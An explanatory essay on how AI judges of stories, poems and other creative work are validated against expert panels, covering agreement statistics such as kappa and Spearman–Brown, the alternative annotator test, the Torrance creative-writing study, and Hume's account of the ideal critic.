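# Expert agreement as the test of AI judges of creative work

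## How an AI judge of creative work is tested against experts

An AI judge of creative work is a model, now usually a large language model, that scores stories, poems, images or pieces of music, or picks the better of two. Some judges are general-purpose models given a written prompt, while others have had extra training on human verdicts. Before relying on a judge, researchers usually check it against an expert panel, made up of people with training or standing in the art who rate the same works independently. If the model's verdicts match the panel's often enough, the researchers let the model take over the rating.

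The idea behind this check dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed that the joint verdict of good critics is the standard of taste. In the early 1980s, psychologists turned the polling of experts into a formal measure of creativity. A high agreement figure does not clearly show that a model can judge quality, however. The model may match a panel because it responds to the things that make a story good, or because it has absorbed the habits and prejudices of the particular experts on the panel, and the figure could be the same in either case.

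### Why researchers turn to experts, and why they want to replace them

Creative work has no answer key. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on training models to score stories, contrasts it with mathematics and programming, where a simple program can mark an answer right or wrong. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) likewise note that open-ended narratives lack "ground truths", meaning answers known to be correct. The judgement of people who know the art is the closest available substitute.

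Expert reading is slow and expensive, and it can be hard to keep consistent. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) reports that one qualified reader needs about half an hour to assess one short story, at a cost of $20. At that rate, a team comparing twenty models on a hundred stories each, with three readers per story, would need 6,000 readings, or $120,000 and 3,000 hours of expert time. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), a study of engineering ideas, attributes interest in automated rating to the burden of scoring thousands of open-ended answers consistently.

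### The procedure

Researchers first choose the works, which need to vary in quality because raters have little to agree about when all the works are similarly good. If the works include both human and machine writing, researchers may give all the writers the same plot or premise, so that raters compare the execution more than the idea.

Next they remove the makers' names, since what raters know about a maker can change their scores. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes an experiment in which undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. One group was told the makers' true ages, another was told the ages reversed, and a third was told no ages. Raters who were told ages gave higher creativity ratings than those who weren't, and it made no difference whether the ages were true.

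The next step is to choose a panel of raters, and research teams differ widely in whom they choose. Some recruit professors, literary agents or published writers. For *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) picked five undergraduates in English and psychology from 47 applicants, as a compromise between professional critics and anonymous online workers. The raters work alone, because if they conferred, a persuasive rater might sway the others, and their agreement would then reflect the discussion more than the works. Depending on the study, they score works on a scale, answer a set of yes-or-no questions, or choose the better of two works.

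The researchers combine the ratings into a reference label, which counts as the correct answer when they score the model. This is usually the panel's majority or mean rating, but it can come from another source. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) bases the label on where each poem was published. Of its 90 poems, 30 came from *Poetry* magazine, 30 from magazines paying $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from an online forum for beginners. The labels for the two magazine groups still depend indirectly on experts, since editors chose those poems. An earlier team had shown the same poems to non-expert readers, whose quality ratings tended to reverse this order and put the beginners' poems near the top, which is a reason to pay for expert ratings.

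The model then receives the same works and the same question. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), for example, two human annotators scored literary texts for originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. Because their scores agreed closely, the researchers used the average as a gold standard. They compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it and chose Claude as their judge because its scores were closer. GPT-4o had tended to score machine-written texts above human ones. Two annotators are a weak basis for a gold standard, and any bias they shared would have influenced the choice of judge.

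Researchers report agreement between an AI judge and experts as a percentage of matching verdicts, a correlation between two sets of scores, or kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These figures mean little until they are compared with how well the experts agree among themselves. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) made this comparison using pairs of machine-written research reports, not art. When choosing the better report in each pair, the judge matched individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time and chance would give 50%. The judge also sided with the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which is too wide to say with confidence that the judge's lead is real.

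The usual measures of agreement give no cut-off for deciding whether a model can replace human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a rule for this decision. Suppose five critics have scored sixty poems. The researcher sets one critic aside and checks, for each poem, whether that critic's score or the model's is closer to the other four critics' scores, counting a tie for both. The researcher then calculates the percentage of poems counted for each, subtracts a small allowance from the critic's percentage because human rating costs more, and runs a significance test on the difference. The researcher repeats this for each critic, corrects for running five tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the critics. The procedure needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried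 it on ten datasets of text and image labelling, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

Because of the allowance, a model can "beat" a critic even when it scores slightly lower. The only standard is the other critics' judgments, so a model passes by resembling the group, whatever the group is responding to. The same is true of *AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer version for the common case where different experts read different works. It repeatedly draws small panels from the human ratings, replaces one person's rating with the model's, and checks that agreement within the panel falls by no more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough for this test.

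### What the validated judge is for

The most familiar use of AI judges is ranking. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of language models for marketing work, had three models from different companies score other models' answers to creativity tests from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The three produced broadly similar rankings, but that doesn't show that they agree with people. Researchers also use model judges to label new collections of text and clean up old ones, as Calderon and colleagues note, so their judgments affect what later models learn from.

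The most consequential use of an AI judge is as a reward model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a text, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scores well. A checking program can score mathematics, but scoring fiction requires something that imitates a reader. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) presents a story judge for this purpose that writes out its reasons along with its verdict. Fein and colleagues collected 43,827 pairs of stories with human preferences so that others could train such models. A fault does more damage in a reward model than in a judge used only for ranking, where it misplaces a few models in a table, because the model being trained learns to produce what the judge overrates.

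### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Most of the procedure comes from the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. According to Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, most researchers in the 1970s regarded creativity as a trait of unusual people and measured it with pencil-and-paper tests. Amabile wanted to know how surroundings, such as a promised reward or the prospect of an evaluation, affect the creativity of ordinary people, so she needed a way to measure what they made. Hennessey and colleagues describe a typical experiment, in which participants had about fifteen minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly" from a piece of cardboard, glue and coloured paper. About ten judges, usually artists or art students, then rated the collages.

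Amabile defined a product as "creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". Appropriate observers are people familiar with the domain, so far more people qualify to judge collages than physics. The rules for judging follow from this definition. Judges have roughly equal experience, do not confer, and see the works in different random orders. They normally do not know who made each work. The researcher gives them no criteria or training, and Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, add that nobody should ask them to explain or defend their ratings. Judges use a scale of at least three points and rate the works only against one another, so a poem that scores high among mediocre poems might score much lower among better ones.

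Panels have ranged from 2 to 40 judges, with an average just over ten. Researchers usually test a panel's success by its reliability, meaning how closely its ratings would match those of other similar raters. They accept a reliability of 0.70 or more, and Baer and McKool report that expert panels typically score between 0.70 and 0.90.

In most of science, a measure can be reliable without being valid, meaning that it gives consistent results but doesn't capture what it is meant to capture. Five thermometers can agree perfectly and all be wrong, because the temperature of the room does not depend on what they show. Amabile's definition, however, makes agreement between judges part of what "creative" means. Hennessey and colleagues state that in this method such agreement is "by definition" equivalent to validity. If appropriate judges independently agree that a product is highly creative,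 researchers must accept that it is. A panel that agrees therefore cannot be wrong about a product's creativity, at least for its own time and place.

Users of the technique do not rely entirely on agreement. When they apply it to a new kind of task, they also have judges rate technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, to check that "creative" does not just mean neat or likeable. In Amabile's collage studies, as Baer and McKool report them, creativity ratings correlated at 0.81 with novel use of materials and only 0.13 with technical goodness. This result is reassuring, but the check would seem unnecessary if agreement alone made a collage creative. Baer and McKool defend the technique on the more modest grounds that prize committees also ask experts and that nobody has a better measure at any given time. They grant that experts of different periods disagree, but think this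 matters little for the everyday work of students and volunteers, which is seldom cutting-edge.

Two features of the original setting do not carry over easily to AI judges. The panel rated works relative to others in the same pool, whereas a reward model scores texts that no panel has compared. The definition also refers to observers who know the domain, but it does not settle whether a model that matches their ratings counts as such an observer or only predicts their judgments.

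The technique has critics even when all the judges are human. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reviewed how researchers apply it and found little consistency. In one study, two judges rated 439 engineering designs. In another, 134 members of the public, divided among four experimental conditions, rated two mobile phones. Rating scales had from three to ten points, often with no stated reason, and "expert" could mean someone with eight years in a profession or three years of coursework.

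Cseh and Jeffries' most damaging example is a study in which 106 college students rated over 200 poems with a reliability of 0.94, higher than the 0.83 of ten expert poets. When the researchers adjusted the students' figure to a panel of ten, it fell to 0.53. The usual statistics rise as judges are added, so a large enough group can pass the 0.70 mark with only a weak consensus. Passing the mark doesn't guarantee expertise either. In Amabile's own 1982 work, psychologists rating children's collages reached 0.73 and art teachers 0.88, both acceptable. Cseh and Jeffries want to repair the technique with shared standards, not abandon it. Still, anyone claiming that "the experts agreed" should say how many experts there were and who they were.

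### A worked case: the Torrance Test of Creative Writing

A 2023 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues shows every stage of the procedure and is among its best-known applications to fiction. It adapts the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which score people on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration through tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object. To score finished stories instead, the researchers asked eight people with a background in creative writing how they would recognise each of the four qualities on the page, then reduced their 126 suggestions to 14 yes/no tests. These include whether the ending feels "natural and earned", whether the story avoids clichés, and whether it works on more than one level of meaning. Using set criteria departs from Amabile's rule against imposing them, though these criteria came from experts.

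The researchers took 12 short stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each plot in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each wrote a story from that sentence, for a total of 36 machine stories. The models' drafts tended to be short, and evaluators of machine text are known to favour longer texts, so the researchers had the models expand each draft until its length was within 200 words of the original's.

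Ten new experts judged the stories: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with a master's degree in the field. Three of them read each group of four stories, shuffled and without names, and answered all 14 questions for each story with a written reason. Nobody told them that every group held one human story and three machine ones. This produced 2,016 verdicts. The researchers then asked the three models the same 14 questions about the same 48 stories and compared each model's answers with the majority answers of the three experts.

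| Writer | Share of tests passed, according to the experts | Mean kappa with the expert majority, when the model acted as judge |
|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* authors | 84.7% | (not applicable) |
| Claude v1.3 | 30.0% | −0.006 |
| GPT-4 | 27.9% | 0.035 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 0.016 |

The experts' preference between the stories was just as lopsided. They ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group 89% of the time. They agreed only moderately on individual tests, with a mean kappa of 0.41. Kappa ranged from 0.27, for coherence and for the balance of scene and summary, to 0.66, for originality of theme and for layered meaning. Their counts of how many tests a story passed correlated at 0.69, so two experts could disagree about which tests a story passed and still give it similar totals. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend using the 14 tests only as a set.

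The choice of stories probably accounts for part of the 0.69. They ranged from magazine fiction by celebrated authors to stories by GPT-3.5, so almost any rater would get the broad order right. Ranking 48 *New Yorker* stories would have been much harder. Even with the names removed, when the experts guessed where each story came from, they attributed those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to an AI more than 80% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also warn that their experts came from "highbrow" literary fiction, so the tests may reflect Western literary taste, for example by marking down a story that deliberately withholds a satisfying ending.

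The models failed as judges, with kappas near zero, which means that their answers matched the expert majority about as often as chance would produce. They did so even though the prompts explained each question at length and told the model to list the relevant elements of the story before answering. GPT-4 did best on clichés (0.31) and variety of perspective (0.26), and it was the only model to score above 0.2 on any test. For a couple of the tests, the researchers also added sample expert answers to the prompt, but this brought no real gain. Claude v1.3 wrote the machine-written stories that the experts liked best but had the lowest average kappa as a judge, although differences between scores this close to zero carry little information.

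All three models are several generations old, and later judges have come much closer to human raters. However, *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), a paper on generating long literary reviews, still builds on the 14 tests and cites the experts' strong agreement on totals as support for using them as a set.

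## What an agreement figure measures

The experts who read stories for Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed with one another at a mean kappa of 0.41 on single tests and a correlation of 0.69 on totals, though both figures come from the same verdicts. Much of the gap arises because errors in single verdicts tend to average out in a total. The same averaging can let a model agree with experts more closely than they agree with one another, which readers can easily mistake for better taste.

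### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of works on which two raters give the same verdict. If two critics each pass or fail the same 100 stories and agree on 80, their agreement is 80%. But raters who pass nearly everything will often agree even if they assign their verdicts at random.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that there could have been:

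κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed share of matching verdicts. C is the share that would match if each rater kept the same pass rate but chose which stories to pass at random. If one rater passes a share p of the stories and the other a share q, then C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose each critic passes 80 of the 100 stories. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so C is 0.68 and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. If each critic passes only 50, C is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

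| | Each critic passes 80 | Each critic passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 70 stories | 40 stories |
| Both fail | 10 stories | 40 stories |
| Critics differ | 20 stories | 20 stories |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. In the first column, each critic fails 20 stories but only ten of them are the same, so one critic's "fail" is a poor guide to the other's. A judge that passed every story would match the first critic 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 80%.

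Kappa depends on the works being rated as well as on the raters. The same two critics could get a lower kappa on a set of mostly good stories than on a mixed set, so kappas from different sets are hard to compare.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to panels of three or more. For each work, the researcher finds the share of pairs of raters who agree. With three raters, a unanimous verdict scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. A is now the average of these scores. Chance agreement, C, is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all verdicts that are passes. If three critics are unanimous on 60 stories and split on 40, A is 0.73, and if half of all their verdicts are passes, Fleiss's kappa is 0.47. Krippendorff's alpha, which *AltRA-Test* is based on, follows the same principle but can also be used with missing ratings and ordered scales.

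### Scores and rankings

When raters use a scale, scores of 4 and 5 are closer to agreement than scores of 1 and 5, but ordinary kappa treats both pairs as equal mismatches. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two scores, and with quadratic weights it is proportional to the square of that distance, so the penalty for a three-point gap is nine times that for a one-point gap.

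The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, two raters scored seven mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Those ratings give a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A common scale labels the first "moderate" agreement and the last "substantial". The researchers committed to quadratic weights before comparing any ratings, which protects against picking the most flattering figure. They also reported the raw counts because, with only seven items, a single changed rating would have moved the weighted kappa by about 0.13.

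Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The usual version, Pearson's, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only their order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of works and d is the difference between the two ranks that a work receives. Suppose a judge ranks five stories as a critic does, except that it swaps the top two and the bottom two. Four stories are each one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

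A correlation does not depend on the general level of the scores. A judge that scores every story two points higher than the panel does will correlate perfectly with the panel but never give the same score. This doesn't matter if the researchers only want a ranking, but it does if they want to know which stories are good enough to publish. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) gives an approximate conversion from correlation to quadratic-weighted kappa. The two are about equal when both sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and kappa falls as the means or spreads diverge. If the spreads are equal but the means differ by one standard deviation, a correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40.

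### Why averages look more reliable than single verdicts

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, splits each rating into two parts:

X = T + e

T is the score that a work would receive on average from all raters of the same kind. The other part, e, is the individual rater's departure from that average, which may come from tiredness, carelessness or a personal quirk. The reliability of a single rating, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from T:

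r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

If the raters' departures are independent of one another and about equally large, r is also the correlation to expect between any two raters.

Suppose the variance of a critic's scores is 100 units, of which 40 come from the part that all the critics share and 60 from that critic alone. The reliability of one critic is then 0.40. When several critics' scores go into an average, the shared part stays at 40 while the individual parts partly cancel. With three critics the individual part shrinks to 60/3 = 20, and the reliability of the mean is 40/60, or 0.67. With ten it shrinks to 6, and the reliability is 40/46, or 0.87. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the same results for any panel of k raters:

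R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

None of the ten critics has become a better reader, and any two critics' ratings still correlate at only 0.40. By the same formula, a panel of ten reaches a reliability of 0.70, the usual minimum in creativity research, when the reliability of a single rater is only 0.19.

The same effect appears in a very large set of ratings that Uehara (2026) analysed in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*. About 80 trained raters rated each recording of a person speaking English, and most of the speakers were using it as a second language. For fluency, the reliability of one rater was 0.371 and that of the panel's mean was 0.979, which matches the formula's result for 80 raters.

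Totals benefit in a similar way from combining questions rather than raters. A critic who misjudges one of fourteen yes-or-no questions changes that answer completely but moves the total by only one point. This probably explains much of the difference between the two figures in the Torrance study, although kappa and correlation are also different scales. Adding up questions does less to remove a critic's general attitude to a story, because someone who dislikes it for a private reason may mark it down on all fourteen.

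### The ceiling that rater noise sets

Imagine a judge whose score for every work is exactly T, the part that the critics share. It still can't correlate perfectly with any one critic, because the critic's scores also contain an individual part that nobody else could predict. The judge and the critic have only T in common, so their correlation is

var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(X)) = sd(T) / sd(X) = √r

where sd is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. At a reliability of 0.40, the result is √0.40, or 0.63. Two critics correlate at only 0.40, because both sets of scores contain noise, while the judge's scores contain none.

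Against the mean of a panel with reliability R, the same judge would reach √R. A further critic, with the usual amount of noise, would reach √(r × R). The gap between them remains large even when the panel is big:

| Comparison at a single-rater reliability of 0.40 | A judge that captures T exactly | Another critic |
|---|---|---|
| With one critic | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| With the mean of three critics | 0.82 | 0.52 |
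| With the mean of ten critics | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Uto showed that the agreement between two humans is lower than the highest figure a model could reach, although researchers often treat the two as the same. The gap grows as raters become noisier. One test used essays by learners of English, each scored by two raters from a pool of 26. Averaged over six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, the two raters' weighted kappa was 0.50. The estimated ceiling was 0.82, and a model with as much noise as one human rater would have reached 0.58. A model from earlier research had scored 0.685, though on a different split of the essays. By the usual standard this model had outperformed people, but its score was well below the estimated ceiling.

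The speech ratings show that such a result may require little understanding. On average, two of Uehara's raters correlated with each other at 0.39, and a single rater correlated with the panel's mean at 0.62. A simple formula combining five measurements, mostly of speed and pausing, reached 0.764 without taking any account of what the speaker meant. When Uehara added a language model's rating of the transcript, the correlation rose to 0.818, higher than that of 81% of the individual raters. Pauses are a reasonable thing to measure when assessing fluency, but the formula's advantage over a trained rater is that it applies the same rule every time, not that it judges speech better.

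The same thing can happen when raters choose the better of two works. *The Alien Space of Science*, which concerns research reports rather than art, found that the model and an expert agreed 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 58% of the time. Suppose one report in each pair is the general favourite, and each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. Two experts agree when both pick it or both miss it, so they agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A judge that always picked the favourite would agree with each expert 70% of the time. It would also match the majority of five experts on about 84% of pairs, and the model in the study did so on eight pairs out of ten. With so few pairs, the close fit may be partly luck, but the model could have reached these figures without noticing anything that the experts missed.

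On the assumptions above, a judge that beats expert–expert agreement predicts the group's average opinion better than a typical member does, which is useful if researchers want the average opinion. This does not show that the judge has better taste than the experts, because the only standard in the comparison is their own opinion.

### The alternative annotator test

The replacement test that Calderon and colleagues devised sets each critic aside in turn and makes this kind of comparison. In symbols, the model beats a critic if a significance test supports

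f > h − ε

where f is the share of works on which the model is at least as close to the other critics as this critic is, h is the share on which this critic is at least as close as the model, and ε is the allowance for the cost of human rating.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for casual online workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. With ε at 0.2, a model can beat an expert when f is 0.65 and h is 0.75, if there are enough works for a significant result. When the researchers varied ε for four models on their ten datasets, nearly every comparison passed above 0.3 and nearly every one failed below 0.05. The recommended values fall between these extremes, but they give a model the most leeway when it replaces experts. Calderon and colleagues accept any value the researcher can justify, but say it should be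 smaller when the human raters agree poorly.

They also proved that the best judge would always give the panel's majority verdict when raters choose between labels, and the panel's mean when they give numbers. Whichever critic is set aside, this judge would be at least as close to the remaining critics as that critic is, on every work. A judge that only averages the panel's opinions can therefore get a perfect result.

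Passing gives researchers grounds to use the model in place of one more rater from the same pool, for the same question and the same kind of work. The result may not hold even for a closely related question. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, all the models passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features. No model passed on one of the ten datasets, in which experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. That task is probably the closest of the ten to choosing the better of two stories.

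A model can also pass for a poor reason. In one dataset, experts rated news summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and 89% of their scores for consistency were 5. A small model from Mistral also gave mostly 5s and passed on consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model answering 5 every time would have passed too, and offer a version of the test that gives rarer scores more weight. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters for a model to beat, so they want researchers to publish the raters' backgrounds and how closely they agreed with one another.

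Low agreement among the humans is a problem for *AltRA-Test* as well. Its default settings allow a model to increase the panel's disagreement by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by 0.06. If human agreement is only 0.05, it may fall by 0.095, to below zero. In simulations, a model answering at random began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs fell short of this. Agreement was 0.12 for one set of generated images and 0.04 for generated video.

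Across 20 datasets, the 18 models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Results varied more between datasets than between models. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, for example, and none passed on judgments of persuasiveness. Researchers who want to replace a panel of poetry critics would therefore need to run the test on poems.

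### Reliability and validity

A reliable rating may not be a valid measure of a work's quality, but noise limits how valid a rating can be. If a critic's departures from other critics are unrelated to quality, scores with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate with quality at more than 0.63, however one defines quality. Very low agreement therefore makes the ratings less useful for any purpose.

High agreement does not rule out shared bias. In the worked example, if 15 of the 40 shared units came from a common dislike of sentimental endings, every figure would stay the same. Uto defines an essay's "true score" as the average that a population of raters would give it, so "true" here means free of individual noise. Uto also warns that biases shared by the raters do not cancel in an average and can make the real ceiling lower than the calculated one.

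Researchers sometimes present reliability as if it were validity. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that the agreement among their experts "confirms the validity" of their 14 tests for judging stories. This agreement shows that different experts apply the tests fairly consistently. Better evidence of validity is that *New Yorker* stories passed far more of the tests than machine-written ones, although this evidence relies on the judgment of the magazine's editors.

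Where correct answers exist, researchers can check validity directly. One dataset in *AltRA-Test* consists of small photographs with known correct labels, and the average human rater labeled 94% of them correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement with people was a good guide to accuracy here because the people were nearly always right. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges that its test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the human raters. Stories and poems have no correct labels to reveal such errors, so we can judge whether a panel's shared opinion follows quality only from what we know about the panel.

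## Hume's ideal critic and the argument for trusting a panel

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the best-known attempt to say whose shared opinion of a work should count, and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume wrote it in some haste after he withdrew essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul from a planned book and his publisher told him the rest was too slim to print. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred corrections, mostly to the punctuation, but never changed the argument. Philosophers still disagree about how to read the essay, and their readings differ on how much a panel's verdict is worth.

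### Sentiment and the true judge

Hume starts from two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty is a feeling, or "sentiment", in the person who looks or reads. If a thousand people hold different opinions on a matter of fact, only one of the opinions can be true. But a thousand different feelings about the same poem can all be "right", because a feeling does not describe anything outside itself. The other belief is that some verdicts are absurd. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, as the equal of John Milton would be making the same sort of mistake, Hume thinks, as someone who said that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. (He says the same about ranking John Bunyan with Joseph Addison, which has aged less well.)

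Hume reconciles the two beliefs by treating taste as a matter of cause and effect. Beauty is not in the poem, but the poem has features that human beings are naturally disposed to enjoy. Whether a particular person enjoys them depends on that person's condition. A man with a fever cannot judge flavours, and we call the colour that an object has in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, even though colour too depends on the perceiver. Likewise, the feelings that set the standard in art are those of people whose taste is in good order. Hume lists five qualities that such people have:

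| Quality | What it involves | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Noticing every ingredient of a work, however faint or mixed with others | The critic responds only to the most obvious features |
| Practice | Long experience of the art, and more than one reading of the work | The verdict is confused and hesitant |
| Comparison | Knowing works of different kinds and degrees of merit | The critic admires trivial beauties |
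| Freedom from prejudice | Setting aside personal interests and taking the viewpoint that the work requires | The critic's natural feelings are distorted |
| Good sense | Understanding how the parts fit together and serve the work's purpose | The critic misses the beauties of design and reasoning |

Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that practice and comparison are ways of improving taste, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are useful in any kind of thinking. Delicacy is the only one of Hume's five traits that is specific to taste.

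Freedom from prejudice requires more than having no stake in the result. A critic who reads a speech from another country has to imagine being in its original audience, with that audience's opinions and even its prejudices. Someone who judges the speech by the customs of their own country will condemn things that its listeners had good reason to admire.

Hume calls a person with all five qualities a "true judge", though most modern writers say "ideal critic". He thinks such people are rare, and that their joint verdict is "the true standard of taste and beauty". He does not say how to combine their verdicts, or whether they must be unanimous. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* proposes that the joint verdict sets the standard because it includes the critics' legitimate differences, not because they agree. If so, a researcher who averages five critics' scores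 discards part of the standard.

Hume says that whether someone is such a critic is a question of fact. People can argue about whether that person is free from prejudice, and produce evidence. He is also confident that people of delicate taste stand out in society by the soundness of their understanding.

### The key in the hogshead

To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgement in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen were once asked for their opinion of a large cask of wine that was supposed to be excellent because it was old and of a good vintage. After tasting it and thinking it over, both declared it good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone ridiculed them both. When the cask was emptied, an old key with a leather thong tied to it was found at the bottom.

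Suppose the company had tested the kinsmen the way researchers test an AI judge. Ten people taste the wine and say whether they detect leather and whether they detect iron. Eight say no to both questions, and each kinsman says yes to one. The majority label is "no" for both, so each kinsman scores 50%. The kinsmen also disagree with each other on both questions. A man with no sense of taste who always said no would score 100%. He would also agree with the remaining tasters more than either kinsman would, which is the comparison that the alternative annotator test makes.

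As Windsor notes, everyone in Hume's anecdote agrees that the wine is good, and the kinsmen show their better taste only by naming particular faults. If the company had asked only whether the wine was good, all ten would presumably have said yes, including the man who could taste nothing. A panel that gives each story one overall score may therefore be unable to tell a fine judge from a crude one.

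The key also shows only that there was iron and leather in the cask, not that they made the wine worse. In a post on the blog *Aesthetics for Birds*, Thomas Leddy quotes the philosopher James Shelley's explanation of why the discovery nonetheless silences the townspeople. Shelley separates perceiving a quality from feeling pleasure or displeasure at it. The townspeople already accept that a taste of iron spoils wine, and their only failure was not noticing it. On this reading of Hume, people with poor taste respond properly to what they perceive but perceive too little.

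The philosopher Nick Zangwill, replying to Leddy, objects that good judgment takes more than fine perception. Being able to tell apart the huge number of heavy metal sub-genres, for example, does not make someone a good judge of the music. This matters for AI judges because a model could find all of a story's clichés and still be unable to judge how much each one weakens it.

In Hume's story of two wine tasters, a key found in the emptied barrel proves them right. A poem offers no such physical proof, so Hume relies on general rules drawn from works that have pleased people in many countries and ages. To convince a bad critic, a good one states a rule, shows it at work in examples the bad critic already responds to, and then shows that it applies to the disputed work. Windsor gives the example of Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which one disciple's receding hand is too large. A viewer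 who had missed this can see it once someone points it out, and may then admit to having looked less carefully. The rule that hands should be in proportion is not decisive, since a cubist painter may break it without fault, but it gives the two viewers something to check besides how many people agree with each of them.

Hume insists that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate without the key, though harder to prove. He therefore does not think a critic's taste depends on whether others recognise it.

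### The test of time

Hume writes that Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and that readers in Paris and London still admire him. A bad poet may become fashionable through authority or prejudice, but his reputation will not survive among foreigners and later generations. In measurement terms, time replaces the raters with others who have different biases, which adding critics from the same city and decade cannot do.

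Robson argues in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* that if suitable critics in many periods have judged a work excellent, their agreement can give us knowledge that it is. But failing the test of time shows very little about a work's quality, since the work may have been lost, or critics may have undervalued it because of the artist's sex, race or class.

Some reputations also disappear and return. Windsor notes that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth. Historians usually credit the recovery to one critic, Roberto Longhi, which suggests that the test of time depends partly on critics. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts a revival as long as the resulting admiration becomes general and lasts.

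Robson uses only examples whose reputation has lasted well over a century, to avoid disputes about how long is long enough. AI judges mostly score new work, which has no such record. Testing them on classics would not solve this problem, because a language model was probably trained on centuries of praise for Homer and can repeat it without judging the poems.

### Blameless differences

Hume expects even good critics to disagree sometimes, and he names two sources of disagreement that are nobody's fault. The first is temperament. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Some readers notice every blemish, while others forgive twenty faults for one moving passage. Such preferences are "innocent and unavoidable", and no standard can decide between them. A critic goes wrong only by approving of one kind of writing and condemning the rest.

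The other source is the manners of one's age and country. People more easily enjoy characters whose way of life resembles their own. Hume says that French and English audiences dislike Terence's *Andria* because the woman central to the plot never appears on stage, in keeping with ancient ideas of modesty. Unlike a learned reader, an ordinary audience cannot make allowances for this.

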